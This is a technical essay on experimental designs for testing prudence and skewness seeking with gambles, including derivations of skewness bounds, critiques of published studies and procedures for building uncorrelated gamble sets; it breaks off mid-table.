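Ebert and Wiesen attribute much of the variation to kurtosis. They report that 68.6% of choices were prudent when the prudent gamble had the lower kurtosis and 61.6% when it had the higher, a statistically significant difference. But their grouping of the gamble pairs overlooks a change of sign. For the eight pairs with a fixed gain, k is negative in their notation, which swaps the prudent and imprudent gambles in the kurtosis formula. If the listed risks are the ones that students saw, the prudent gamble had the lower kurtosis in the eight pairs where the added risk was negatively skewed. Students chose prudently 60.6% of the time in those pairs and 69.6% of the time in the others. The shape of the added risk mattered (p = 0.01 for this split), but a dislike of kurtosis would have produced the opposite pattern.

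Another of Ebert and Wiesen's tests is less persuasive than it first appears. If the first three moments drive choices, a student's choice in a prudence pair should agree most closely with their choice in the matched Mao pair. Ebert and Wiesen count 7 of 16 prudence pairs as showing a stronger association with the matched Mao pair, and compare this with a chance rate of one in eight. But one in eight is the chance that the matched pair ranks first among the eight Mao pairs, and in their table of correlations it ranks first for only two of the 16 prudence pairs, the number expected by chance.

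One weakness of the design is that each combination of endowment and question wording had its own size of added risk, with the largest possible win or loss ranging from 12 to 120. The small effects that Ebert and Wiesen report for endowment and wording therefore include any effect of the size of the risk.

### Later experiments

Deck and Schlesinger had run prudence tasks shortly before, in *Exploring Higher-Order Risk Effects* (2008). Healthcare Economist's blog post on the study, *Testing for Prudence* (2008), describes a task in which a coin flip pays $9 or nothing. Participants choose whether a second flip, which wins or loses them $1, happens when they have the $9 or when they have nothing. According to the post, 61% answered prudently across six such questions.

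Both outcomes of every added risk were equally likely, so the two gambles in each pair always had equal kurtosis, and the tasks could not separate prudence from skewness seeking. The difference in skewness is also small in the $9 example, at 0.14 compared with 2.31 in ES1. The imprudent gamble has a 25% chance of losing $1, while the prudent one cannot lose money, and participants may well have noticed this possible loss before any difference in skewness.

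Deck and Schlesinger's *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* (2018) later tested whether the way a gamble is displayed affects people's choices. It compared compound gambles with their reduced versions, which have the same payoffs and probabilities and therefore the same skewness. According to Lau and Yoo's *Structural Estimation of Higher Order Risk Attitudes* (2022), the overall results were similar for the two versions, but the correlation between people's responses to them was relatively small. This suggests that many individual choices reflect the display or simple error, even when the average looks stable.

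The basic finding has held up in wider samples. Bougherara and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen found most people in a large sample of Dutch adults to be risk averse and prudent, although less prudent than students. More educated people made more prudent choices. *Higher order risk attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2018) reviews the experimental literature, and later researchers cite it as showing that adults are prudent on average. Losses may be an exception. According to Bougherara and colleagues, Bleichrodt and van Bruggen found that prudence was the standard result when gambles involved only gains, but that imprudence was common when they involved only losses. Reflecting or shifting payoffs around a reference point can evidently change people's choices even when the structure of the prudence pair stays the same.

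Much recent work tries to measure how strong prudence is, because counting prudent choices gives little information about its strength. Ebert and Wiesen (2010) proposed one method in *Joint measurement of risk aversion, prudence and temperance*, and Lau and Yoo describe a later version that finds the payment needed to make the imprudent gamble attractive to a prudent person.

Lau and Yoo offered 123 people reduced gambles with payoffs between 200 and 600 kroner, and varied the probabilities while keeping the payoffs fixed. In their basic task, one gamble pays 600 or 400 with probability 25% each and 300 otherwise, and the other pays 500 with probability 50% and 400 or 200 with probability 25% each. This is an ordinary prudence pair with equal variances. But if the chance of winning the added risk falls from 50% to 40%, the means remain equal at 390 while the variances become 12,900 and 16,900,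 so someone who merely disliked variance would choose the first gamble. Lau and Yoo can still use such choices because they estimate a whole utility function, and they rely on that model, rather than on matched variances, to separate prudence from a dislike of variance.

They found that the average participant was prudent at the top and bottom of the payoff range and neither prudent nor imprudent in between. The same person could therefore choose differently in tasks with different stakes without being inconsistent or making an error. Lau and Yoo also question how well the tasks measure prudence without a theory behind them. They cite a 2020 paper, co-written by Schlesinger, which concedes that the choices may have no specific meaning for prudence outside expected utility theory.

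Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured prudence in 658 children and adolescents without using skewed gambles for their main estimates. They first found the sure amount that each participant valued as much as an even chance of 0 or 140 tokens. They then used that amount as a payoff in further even-chance gambles to trace the participant's utility curve step by step. Prudence was strongly related to health-related behaviour such as excessive smartphone use, but risk aversion was not. Every gamble in this procedure had two equally likely outcomes and therefore zero skewness, so the result concerns the curvature of utility and does not depend on responses to skewness.

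Schneider and Sutter used skewed gambles to check the measure. In one check, reproduced by Healthcare Economist (2025), the first gamble pays 30, 70, 100 or 100 and the second pays 50, 50, 80 or 120, with each payoff equally likely. This is a prudence pair in reduced form. Each gamble is a coin flip between 50 and 100, with an equal chance of winning or losing 20 added to the 50 in the first gamble and to the 100 in the second. The gambles are mirror images with a mean of 75, a variance of 825 and skewness of −0.63 and +0.63. Neither can lose money and their kurtosis is equal, but the best and worst payoffs of the second, prudent gamble are each 20 higher.

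## How far skewness can be separated from loss probability and extreme payoffs

With a third outcome, the two gambles in Ebert and Wiesen's ES1 pair (with 40 added to every payoff) have the same loss probability, but their best and worst payoffs still differ. An experimenter can match those too by using more outcomes, but has to give up increasing amounts of skewness to do so.

### Loss probability with four outcomes

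Baumann uses the three gambles below to show that loss probability need not rise or fall steadily with skewness. All three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Gamble | Payoffs (probabilities) | Skewness | Loss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −2 (10%), −1 (25%), 0.385 (25%), 0.885 (40%) | −0.76 | 35% |
| J | −1.4 (10%), −1 (25%), −0.288 (25%), 1.155 (40%) | +0.09 | 60% |
| K | −1.5 (10%), −1 (24%), 0.043 (40%), 1.434 (26%) | +0.19 | 34% |

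The worst payoff doesn't follow skewness either, since K is more skewed than J but can lose slightly more. The best payoff does rise with skewness across the three gambles.

The loss probabilities depend heavily on one payoff. K pays 0.043 with probability 40%, which counts as a gain only because the reference point is exactly zero. If someone regarded any payoff below 0.05 as a loss, the three loss probabilities would be 35%, 60% and 74%, rising with skewness.

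Three other gambles in the same paper all have a 20% chance of a loss, although Baumann uses them to make a different point. Each has a 10% chance of losing about 2 and a 10% chance of losing about 1. Their skewness is 0.19, 0.33 and 1.21. The most skewed gamble has the largest possible loss of the three, at 2.1, but it also has a 1% chance of paying 6.06. That payoff adds 2.22 to the gamble's skewness, which is more than its total of 1.21.

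Baumann does prove one connection between loss probability and the gap between mean and median. A gamble whose mean is below its median is never more likely to end below its mean than a gamble whose mean is above its median. The two chances can be equal, as in Baumann's mirror-image pair. One gamble pays −1.6 (10%), −0.5 (40%), 0.004 (30%) or 1.794 (20%), and the other reverses the signs. Their skewness is +0.70 and −0.70, but both lose half the time. This match is even more sensitive to the reference point than K's loss probability. Raising the reference point by a hundredth of a standard deviation increases the first gamble's loss probability to 80% and leaves the second's at 50%.

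A gamble and its mirror image are equally likely to pay less than the mean only if each is as likely to pay less than the mean as more. If the mean is not a possible payoff, the probability of paying less than the mean must therefore be 50% for both, as in that example.

### The limit set by the best and worst payoffs

A slightly longer argument tightens the earlier limit, under which skewness cannot exceed the best payoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Let Z be the payoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that Z has an average of 0, Z² has an average of 1, and Z³ has an average equal to the skewness, s. Let b be the largest value of Z. The product (b − Z)(Z + 1/b)² is never negative, because Z never exceeds b and the second factor is a square. Multiplying it out gives

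(b − Z)(Z + 1/b)² = −Z³ + (b − 2/b)Z² + (2 − 1/b²)Z + 1/b

The average of the right-hand side is −s + b − 2/b + 1/b. Since this cannot be negative either,

s ≤ b − 1/b

Skewness equals the limit only when the gamble has two outcomes, with Z equal to either b or −1/b. The better payoff then has probability 1/(1 + b²). Baumann's lottery ticket has b = 20 and reaches the limit, with a skewness of 20 − 1/20 = 19.95.

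Reversing the sign of every payoff gives the corresponding bound for losses. If the worst payoff is a standard deviations below the mean, skewness is at least 1/a − a. A gamble whose payoffs are all within three standard deviations of the mean therefore has skewness between −8/3 and 8/3 (about ±2.67).

Meer and Weeks (2024) published both limits in *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments* and credit an earlier derivation to Smołalski. They prove the result for two-outcome distributions, show that mixing distributions with the same mean cannot take skewness outside the limits, then use the fact that any discrete distribution is a mixture of two-outcome distributions with its mean. The paper's introduction gives the upper limit with the wrong sign, so the formula is better taken from the derivation later in the paper.

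Their main case is a quantity that cannot be negative, which in an experiment means a gamble with no losses. Its skewness is at least σ/μ − μ/σ, so it can be negatively skewed only if its standard deviation is below its mean. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, for example, the minimum skewness is 1.5, which is the skewness of a gamble that pays 10 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster set the standard deviation at a third of the mean, and their negatively skewed gamble has the lowest skewness this allows, −2.67.

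The limit also implies that a gamble with skewness s must have a best payoff at least (s + √(s² + 4))/2 standard deviations above the mean. This minimum is 1.62 for a skewness of 1, 2.41 for 2 and 3.30 for 3. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) gives the equivalent result for the lower end of a distribution and uses it to estimate firms' average inefficiency. If inefficiency cannot fall below zero and is not positively skewed, its average must be at least as large as its standard deviation.

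A highly skewed gamble must have a payoff far from the mean on the side of the long tail. But a gamble whose best payoff is far above the mean can have little or no skewness, because an equally distant and equally likely worst payoff can cancel the best payoff's effect.

### Loss probability when the extremes are limited

*Sharp Upper Bounds for Probability on an Interval* (Skibinsky, 1976) gives the largest possible probability that a payoff falls within a given range when the first three moments and the lower and upper limits on payoffs are known. The same kind of calculation gives the range of loss probabilities possible at each level of skewness. The figures below use the mean as the reference point and allow no payoff more than three standard deviations from it.

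| Skewness | Lowest loss probability | Highest loss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 91.7% |
| 2.44 | 50% | 90.6% |
| 2.67 | 90% | 90% |

For a positive skewness s below 8/3, a single three-outcome gamble gives both ends of the range of loss probabilities. Its payoffs, in standard deviations from the mean, are 3 with probability 1/(3(6 − s)), s − 3 with probability 1/((6 − s)(3 − s)), and 0 otherwise. At s = 2, it pays 3 with probability 1/12, −1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 2/3. A payoff of exactly 0 is not a loss, so the loss probability is 25%. Lowering the middle payoff slightly makes it a loss too, which raises the loss probability to almost 91.7%.

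Designers can thus choose the loss probability almost freely at moderate levels of skewness, but the maximum skewness allows only one value. A mirror-image pair in which both gambles lose half the time can have a skewness arbitrarily close to ±2.44, compared with ±2.67 for a two-outcome pair with the same limits on its payoffs, so matching loss probability reduces the attainable skewness only slightly. However, the gambles closest to the ±2.44 limit rely on payoffs just beside the reference point, so the match is as fragile as in Baumann's pair.

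### Three equally likely payoffs

An experimenter who worries about probability weighting may prefer to keep every probability the same and vary only the amounts, as Burke and Tobler did in their brain study. With three equally likely payoffs, however, skewness can't be separated from the extreme payoffs.

Once the mean and variance are fixed, three payoffs have only one degree of freedom left. Measure the payoffs in standard deviations from the mean and call them x, y and z. They add up to 0 and their squares add up to 3. When three numbers add up to 0, their cubes add up to three times their product, so the skewness is simply xyz. The other two payoffs add up to −z and their squares add up to 3 − z², which makes their product z² − 3/2. Therefore

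Skewness = z³ − 1.5z

The same equation holds for x and y. The three payoffs are its three solutions, so the skewness determines the best, middle and worst payoffs.

| Skewness | Worst payoff | Middle payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.50 | −1.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 0 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.37 | 1.37 |
| +0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |

As skewness rises, the best and worst payoffs always rise and the middle payoff always falls. Responses in a brain region that responded only to the best payoff would therefore put these gambles in the same order as responses in one that responded to skewness. Collecting more data would not help, because a regression could separate the two only by assuming a particular shape for each response.

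Lawford (2026), in *Exact finite-sample geometry of the Jarque-Bera statistic*, reaches the same result while studying a test of whether data follow a normal distribution. Skewness and kurtosis are calculated the same way for three data points as for three equally likely payoffs. Lawford describes the three points by a single angle θ, with skewness equal to cos(3θ)/√2, so skewness always lies between −0.707 and 0.707. The only advantage of this design is that kurtosis stays at 1.5 as skewness changes.

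For n equally likely payoffs, the largest possible skewness is (n − 2)/√(n − 1), which occurs when one payoff differs from the rest and the rest are all equal. This limit is 1.15 for four payoffs, 1.5 for five and 2.67 for ten. With ten payoffs, the gamble that reaches the limit has two outcomes, with probabilities of 10% and 90%. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, traces the formula to Wilkins in 1944 and an independent derivation by Kirby in 1974. The limits in his table are slightly too high. The formula can also be written as √(n − 1) − 1/√(n − 1), but his program subtracts 1/(n − 1) instead of 1/√(n − 1), which gives 0.914 for three values instead of 0.707.

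The formula also matters when participants learn about a gamble by watching sample outcomes. The skewness of ten draws cannot exceed 2.67, whatever the gamble's true skewness. Cox simulated 10,000 samples of 50 draws from a distribution with a skewness of 6.18, and the average skewness within a sample was only 2.62. An analysis that uses a gamble's stated skewness can therefore use a value far from the skewness participants saw.

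If all payoffs are equally likely, a gamble needs at least six of them to be skewed and still have the same extremes and the same chance of falling below the mean as its mirror image. One such gamble pays −6, −3, −3, 1, 5 or 6 on the roll of a die, and its mirror image pays −6, −5, −1, 3, 3 or 6. Each loses on three of the six faces. Their skewness is only ±0.14, so only a strong response to skewness would be visible.

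### Three levels of control

Unequal probabilities allow more skewness. Each row below gives a gamble with a mean of 0 and its mirror image, which has the same variance and kurtosis. Where two values appear, the first is for the positively skewed gamble.

| Outcomes | Positively skewed gamble | Mirror image | Skewness | Loss probability | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
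| Two | −1 (90%), 9 (10%) | −9 (10%), 1 (90%) | ±2.67 | 90%, 10% | 9, 1 | −1, −9 |
| Three | −6 (50%), 1 (40%), 26 (10%) | −26 (10%), −1 (40%), 6 (50%) | ±2.07 | 50% in both | 26, 6 | −6, −26 |
| Five | −7 (5%), −2 (45%), 1 (36%), 6 (9%), 7 (5%) | −7 (5%), −6 (9%), −1 (36%), 2 (45%), 7 (5%) | ±0.49 | 50% in both | 7 in both | −7 in both |

The two-outcome pair is a Mao pair, so a preference between its gambles could still be due to loss probability or to the highest or lowest payoff. Its skewness is 8/3, the limit for payoffs within three standard deviations of the mean.

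The three-outcome pair removes loss probability from that list. The variance of the positively skewed gamble is 0.5 × 36 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 676 = 86, and its third central moment is −108 + 0.4 + 1,757.6 = 1,650. Dividing by 86^1.5 gives a skewness of 2.07. The best payoff is 2.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest skewness possible at that distance is 2.45, so limiting the loss probability to one half reduces skewness only a little. The two gambles have the same loss probability for any reference point between −1 and 1, because neither has a payoff inside that interval.

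Three outcomes are not enough to match the extreme payoffs as well. Suppose the best and worst payoffs are equally far from the mean and the gamble loses half the time. If the middle payoff is a gain, the worst payoff is the only loss, so it has probability 50%. Only the best payoff with probability 50% could balance it, which leaves no probability for the middle payoff. The same argument rules out a middle payoff that is a loss.

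The two five-outcome gambles have the same extreme payoffs with the same probabilities. Each has a variance of 2.45 + 1.8 + 0.36 + 3.24 + 2.45 = 10.3. The third central moment of the positively skewed gamble is −17.15 − 3.6 + 0.36 + 19.44 + 17.15 = 16.2, which gives a skewness of 0.49. Skewness drops so far because the payoffs of −7 and 7 cancel in the third moment but contribute 4.9 to the variance, nearly half the total.

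Because of that drop, an experimenter needs more trials to detect a response to skewness. If the response is proportional to skewness and equally noisy for all gambles, the three-outcome pair requires about 1.7 times as many trials as the two-outcome pair to detect it equally well, and the five-outcome pair requires about 30 times as many.

Making the extreme payoffs rarer recovers some of the lost skewness. If −7 and 7 each have a probability of 1% instead of 5%, and the other probabilities grow in proportion, skewness doubles to 0.98. But people may ignore a 1% chance of losing 7, and then the largest loss they notice would be 6 in one gamble and 2 in the other. With the extremes still at 5%, changing the inner payoffs can raise skewness to about 0.91, but only if the gain of 6 is moved so close to 7 that the two are practically equal. The gambles then differ greatly in the chance of winning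 about 7, even though the chance of winning exactly 7 is the same.

Adding a constant to every payoff helps when it is unclear which reference point participants use. With 10 added, the five-outcome gambles pay between 3 and 17 and have a mean of 10. Neither can lose money, and each has a 50% chance of paying less than a sure 10. The two gambles therefore have the same loss probability whether participants measure losses from zero or from the sure amount. No mirror-image pair of skewed two-outcome gambles can achieve this.

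### Why some difference always remains

In the five-outcome pair, the positively skewed gamble has a 5% chance of losing 6 or more, and its mirror image has a 14% chance. Someone who could afford to lose 5 but not 6 would have a good reason to choose the positively skewed gamble even if they didn't care about skewness. But the positively skewed gamble is more likely to lose 2 or more, with a 50% chance compared with 14% for its mirror image.

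Differences of this kind are what skewness consists of. For a gamble X with a mean of 0, the third central moment is

μ₃ = 3 ∫ t² [P(X > t) − P(X < −t)] dt, with t running from 0 upwards

The bracket is the chance of winning more than t minus the chance of losing more than t. In the positively skewed five-outcome gamble, it is 0 for t below 1 and between 6 and 7. Between 1 and 2 it is 14% − 50% = −36%, which contributes −0.36 × (8 − 1) = −2.52. Between 2 and 6 it is 14% − 5% = 9%, which contributes 0.09 × (216 − 8) = 18.72. These add up to the third central moment, 16.2.

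The mirror image's chance of losing more than t is the original's chance of winning more than t. If the two gambles had the same chance of losing more than t for every t, the bracket would always be 0, and so the skewness would be 0. A skewed gamble and its mirror image can therefore have the same chance of losing anything at all, and the same chance of losing more than one large amount the experimenter chooses, but they cannot have the same chances for losses of every size.

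The same is true of gambles that are not mirror images. MacGillivray (2009) proves in *A crossing theorem for distribution functions and their moments* that if two distributions have the same moments up to order n, their cumulative probabilities cross at least n times. The cumulative probability at a given payoff is the chance of getting that amount or less. If two different gambles have equal means and variances, their cumulative probabilities must therefore cross at least twice, so each gamble is more likely than the other to fall short of some amounts.

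When there are exactly two crossings, as in the five-outcome pair, the theorem also implies that the gamble with the larger third moment has larger fifth and higher odd moments. The experimenter therefore cannot separate the third moment from the fifth by adjusting the amounts while the pattern of crossings stays the same.

A researcher can still choose where the remaining difference falls. The five-outcome pair is useful for testing the theory that people respond to the chance of any loss or to the worst possible payoff. It is no better than the two-outcome pair for testing the theory that they respond to the chance of losing at least 6, which would require different payoffs.

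### Counting free probabilities

The number of payoffs a design needs depends on how many properties the experimenter holds constant. If the n possible payoffs are fixed and only their probabilities vary, n − 3 probabilities are free, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and produce the chosen mean and variance. Each further property held constant reduces that number by one, provided that it is a probability-weighted sum and does not follow from the others. Skewness can vary only if at least one probability remains free.

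| Properties held constant | Payoffs needed for skewness to vary |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 4 |
| Mean, variance and loss probability | 5 |
| Mean, variance, loss probability and kurtosis | 6 |
| Mean, variance, loss probability, kurtosis and the probabilities of the best and worst payoffs | 8 |

The count covers all payoffs that appear in either gamble. The five-outcome pair uses eight payoffs (−7, −6, −2, −1, 1, 2, 6 and 7), which is the minimum needed.

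Payoffs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 illustrate the second row. Giving each a probability of 20% produces a symmetric gamble with a loss probability of 40%. Changing the five probabilities, in order, by −1, +1, +3, −5 and +2 percentage points raises the third central moment by 0.18 and leaves the mean, variance and loss probability unchanged. Making this change four times reduces the probability of winning 1 to zero and raises skewness to 0.25. In the opposite direction, the probability of a zero payoff reaches zero at a skewness of −0.42. Kurtosis rises from 1.5 at the lowest skewness to 1.82 at the highest, because five payoffs are too few to hold it constant as well.

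The count therefore shows only whether skewness can change at all, and the requirement that no probability be negative determines how far.

For mirror-image pairs, it is quicker to count the different distances from the mean instead of the payoffs. Keeping the mean in place, matching loss probability and matching the probabilities of the extremes each require one distance, and skewness requires one more. The two-, three- and five-outcome pairs have two, three and four distances respectively, the minimum in each case. Matching the chance of losing 6 or more as well would require a fifth.

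Taking a weighted average of the probabilities of two gambles matched in this way can produce any skewness between theirs. For the five-outcome pair, equal weights give a symmetric eight-outcome gamble, and other weights give any skewness from −0.49 to +0.49. The mean, variance, kurtosis, loss probability and probabilities of both extremes stay the same, but participants have to take in eight payoffs at once.

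## Assembling a set of gambles and checking its correlations

Regression and brain-imaging studies usually need dozens or hundreds of gambles. If skewness varies independently of each rival property across a set that large, a regression can estimate their effects separately, so no two gambles have to match on every rival property. Experimenters usually get such a set by having a computer list far more gambles than they need and then choosing among them.

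### The selection procedure

1. Fix the mean, the range of payoffs, the number of outcomes, the smallest probability and the steps in which payoffs and probabilities can change.
2. List every gamble within those limits.
3. Compute each gamble's variance, skewness and kurtosis, along with every rival property that could explain a response, such as loss probability, median, and best and worst payoffs.
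4. Choose target levels of variance and skewness. Five levels of each give 25 targets.
5. Select the gamble nearest to each target, after dividing variance and skewness by their ranges so that neither dominates the distance.
6. Compute the correlation of skewness with every other property in the selected set, and its variance inflation factor.
7. If any of these is too high, replace some gambles with the next nearest and repeat step 6.

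The list in step 2 can be very long. In *Dissociable Influences of Skewness and Valence on Economic Choice and Neural Activity*, Wright, Symmonds and colleagues (2013) used gambles with four outcomes between £0 and £24, whose probabilities were at least 0.1 and varied in steps of 0.05. If the four payoffs are different whole-pound amounts, these limits allow 5,755,750 gambles, before the experimenter discards those with the wrong mean.

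Excluding very small probabilities reduces the scope for probability weighting, but it also limits skewness. If every payoff has a probability of at least 0.1, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so skewness must lie between −2.67 and 2.67.

Variance is the easiest property to adjust, because rescaling a gamble around its mean does not change the other properties of its shape. An experimenter can therefore find suitable shapes first and rescale them afterwards, though some of the payoffs will then be awkward amounts.

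Step 3 is the easiest to cut short. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) offers six language models three risky options: a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. Each has an expected loss of 10% of the stake. Their variances are 0.81, 2.43 and 7.29, and the paper interprets any shift among them as a preference about variance. But skewness also rises across the options, from 0 to 1.15 to 2.67, as does loss probability, from 50% to 75% to 90%. A model that moves to the riskiest option could be responding to any of these three properties.

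Step 6 requires a more general variance inflation factor than the two-predictor version. The experimenter regresses skewness on all the rivals together and calculates 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in skewness that the rivals jointly explain. This factor can be very large even when no single correlation looks high.

In much of psychology, researchers used to do step 7 by hand. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* describes them laboriously adding and removing items to match their sets on several variables. In their 2011 brain study, Symmonds and colleagues chose at random between two gambles that were equally close to a target, and resampled the set until variance and skewness were almost unrelated to the number of outcomes.

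Slivkoff and Gallant (2020), in *Design of Complex Experiments Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, propose replacing this cycle of adjusting and checking with a single optimisation. Their case studies are neuroimaging experiments, but the method suits gambles well. Each candidate gamble gets a variable that equals 1 if it is in the set and 0 if not. The experimenter fixes the size of the set and requires the skewness values of the selected gambles to add up to zero. The covariance between skewness and any rival is then the average of their product over the selected gambles. Setting that average to zero is a linear condition, which this method can handle, and the experimenter can impose one for each rival. The program then looks for the set with the widest spread of skewness among those that meet all the conditions. If no set meets them, the experimenter has to relax a condition or go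 back to step 1.

### Adding every mirror image

A simpler way to remove some of the correlations is to include the mirror image of every gamble. If a gamble has skewness s and variance v, its mirror image has skewness −s and the same variance, so the products sv and −sv cancel. Average skewness is also zero, so the covariance between skewness and variance is exactly zero. For the same reason, skewness is uncorrelated with every other property that reflection leaves unchanged, including the mean, kurtosis, the number of outcomes, the smallest probability and the distance between the best and worst payoffs.

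The argument fails for properties that reflection changes. If a gamble's median is 3 below the mean, its mirror image's median is 3 above. Skewness and the median's deviation from the mean both change sign, so their products add up instead of cancelling. Reflection also swaps the best and worst payoffs' distances from the mean, and the chances of finishing above and below it. Adding mirror images therefore does not guarantee that skewness is uncorrelated with the median, the best payoff, the worst payoff or loss probability.

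Mirror images also have to fit within the payoff range. A gamble that pays 0, 11 or 34 with a mean of 10 cannot lose money, but its mirror image pays 20, 9 or −14. An experimenter who wants only gains should centre the range on the mean, as Wright and colleagues did with a mean of £12.

The cancellation also requires analyzing the whole set. In the nine two-outcome gambles tabulated earlier, skewness is uncorrelated with kurtosis overall, but the correlation is 0.98 among the four positively skewed gambles. A researcher who estimates separate effects for positive and negative skewness therefore cannot rely on the mirror images to cancel such correlations.

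### A set of four gambles

A small example shows the uses and limits of mirror images. Gamble A loses 10 with probability 0.3, wins 1 with probability 0.6 and wins 24 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 30 + 0.6 + 57.6 = 88.2. Gamble B starts as a loss of 4 with probability 0.7, a win of 6 with probability 0.2 and a win of 16 with probability 0.1. Its mean is also 0, but its variance is 44, so we multiply its payoffs by √(88.2/44) = 1.416 to match A's variance. The table gives the rescaled payoffs.

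| Gamble | Payoffs (probabilities) | Skewness | Kurtosis | Loss probability | Median | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 (30%), 1 (60%), 24 (10%) | +1.31 | 4.65 | 30% | 1 | 24 | −10 |
| B | −5.66 (70%), 8.49 (20%), 22.65 (10%) | +1.40 | 3.61 | 70% | −5.66 | 22.65 | −5.66 |
| Mirror image of A | −24 (10%), −1 (60%), 10 (30%) | −1.31 | 4.65 | 70% | −1 | 10 | −24 |
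| Mirror image of B | −22.65 (10%), −8.49 (20%), 5.66 (70%) | −1.40 | 3.61 | 30% | 5.66 | 5.66 | −22.65 |

As skewness rises, loss probability falls between A and its mirror image but rises between B and its mirror image. These patterns nearly cancel, so the correlation between skewness and loss probability is only 0.03. It would be exactly zero if A and B had the same skewness. Each of the two loss probabilities in the set also occurs once with positive and once with negative skewness, so separating skewness from loss probability does not require assuming that people respond linearly to loss probability.

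The match in loss probability holds only for reference points between −1 and 1, because A pays 1 and its mirror image pays −1, each with probability 60%. If participants compare the gambles with a sure 2, their chances of falling short are 90%, 70%, 70% and 30%, in the order of the table, and the correlation with skewness rises to 0.70.

The extreme payoffs are a more serious problem. Skewness has a correlation of 0.98 with both the best and the worst payoff, and −0.60 with the median. With the best payoff as the only other predictor, skewness has a variance inflation factor of about 28.

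Adding symmetric gambles helps separate skewness from the best payoff alone, but not from the best and worst payoffs together. A gamble that pays −21 or 21 with probability 10% each and 0 otherwise has a variance of 88.2, as does a coin flip between −9.39 and 9.39. Adding these two to the set lowers the correlation between skewness and the best payoff to 0.87, and the two-predictor variance inflation factor to about 4. But if the regression includes both the best and the worst payoff, the factor is about 254 with or without the symmetric gambles. This is because skewness in this set is almost exactly proportional to the sum of the best and worst payoffs, and a symmetric gamble fits that pattern, since its skewness and the sum are both zero.

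The set lacks a skewed gamble whose extremes are equally far from the mean. The five-outcome pair from the previous section has this property. Rescaling that pair to the same variance and adding it to the original four gambles lowers the factor from 254 to about 15. Standard errors would still be nearly four times as large as with uncorrelated predictors, mostly because the five-outcome gambles have a skewness of only ±0.49.

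### Checks that are often left out

Many papers report only the correlation between variance and skewness. For instance, *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk* describes 252 four-outcome gambles in which that correlation is below 0.01. This shows that a linear effect of variance does not explain a response to skewness, but it doesn't rule out loss probability or extreme payoffs.

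Whenever participants choose between a gamble and a sure amount, the experimenter should separately check the chance that the gamble beats that amount. If the sure amount changes during the experiment, the experimenter should compute this chance for each amount, because a set of gambles can pass the check at one amount and fail it at another. The four-gamble set passes when the sure amount is 0 but fails when it rises to 2.

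The number of outcomes and the smallest probability can also change with skewness. In *Loving the Longshot*, Grossman and Eckel (2009) first had participants choose among a sure amount and five gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. They then offered skewed gambles with the same means and standard deviations, which had a 50% chance of a low payoff, a 49% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of a large one. Moving from zero to positive skewness added a third outcome and cut the smallest probability from 50% to 1%. A later task increased skewness again without changing the probabilities, so comparing the two skewed tasks avoids both problems.

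However, everyone saw the tasks in order of increasing skewness, so the order was another possible explanation for the results. Taylor (2020), in *Liking the long-shot … but just as a friend*, reversed the order and removed possible losses, and found a weaker preference for the skewed gambles.

A gamble generator can vary a gamble's shape without changing its rarest probability. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes one that supplied problems for a choice-prediction competition. It sets the number of outcomes separately from the shape, which can be symmetric, right-skewed or left-skewed. For all three shapes, the rarest probability with n outcomes is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% with three outcomes and less than 1% with eight. Shape and rarest probability are therefore unrelated if each shape appears equally often with each number of outcomes.

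An experimenter also has to choose between standardised skewness and the raw third central moment. Symmonds, Moran and colleagues (2013), in *The chronometry of risk processing in the human cortex*, used the raw version because a polynomial approximation to a utility function contains raw moments. They noted that the two measures are correlated in practice and that they were not trying to test one against the other. The two can still differ greatly. In the levodopa study, variance ran from 1.7 to 30.9 and the raw third moment from −38.6 to 38.6. A third moment of 38.6 would be a standardised skewness of 0.22 at the highest variance, but about 2.6 at a variance of 6.

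Those figures also show that two variables can be strongly related even when their correlation is zero. With no probability below 0.1, a gamble with a variance of 1.7 cannot have a third moment beyond ±5.9, so large third moments, positive or negative, occur only when the variance is high. The positive and negative values cancel in the correlation, but anything that responds to the size of the third moment but not its sign will also tend to correlate with variance. Plotting skewness against each rival reveals such patterns, as does repeating the correlations with the absolute value of skewness and within each level of variance.

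### Ten equally likely prizes

In *Skewness Seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto adapted a well-known test of risk aversion by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants in the original test make ten choices between a safe and a risky gamble. The probability of the higher prize rises from row to row, which makes the risky gamble more attractive. This also lowers the skewness of both gambles, from 2.67 in the first row to −2.67 in the ninth. When someone switches to the risky gamble could therefore depend on their response to skewness as well as to variance.

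Åstebro and colleagues instead changed the prizes. Each gamble had ten equally likely prizes, shown as ten bars, some of which could be the same amount. Participants chose between a safe and a risky gamble in each of ten rows. They went through the rows three times, with risky gambles whose skewness was 0, 1.69 or 2.67. The safe gambles were symmetric and stayed the same, and the risky gamble in each row kept the same mean and variance all three times. The participants were 148 Canadian students and 131 executives on a course in France, and some played for stakes twenty times as high as the others.

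The *Supplementary Material* lists every prize, so readers can check the rival explanations. In the fifth row, the safe gamble pays between 248 and 312 cents, with a mean of 280. The risky gamble has a mean of about 298 and a variance of about 35,000 to 36,000 in all three conditions.

| Skewness of risky gamble | Kurtosis | Different prizes | Worst prize | Best prize | Chance of more than 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
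| 0 | 1.33 | 10 | 51 | 545 | 50% |
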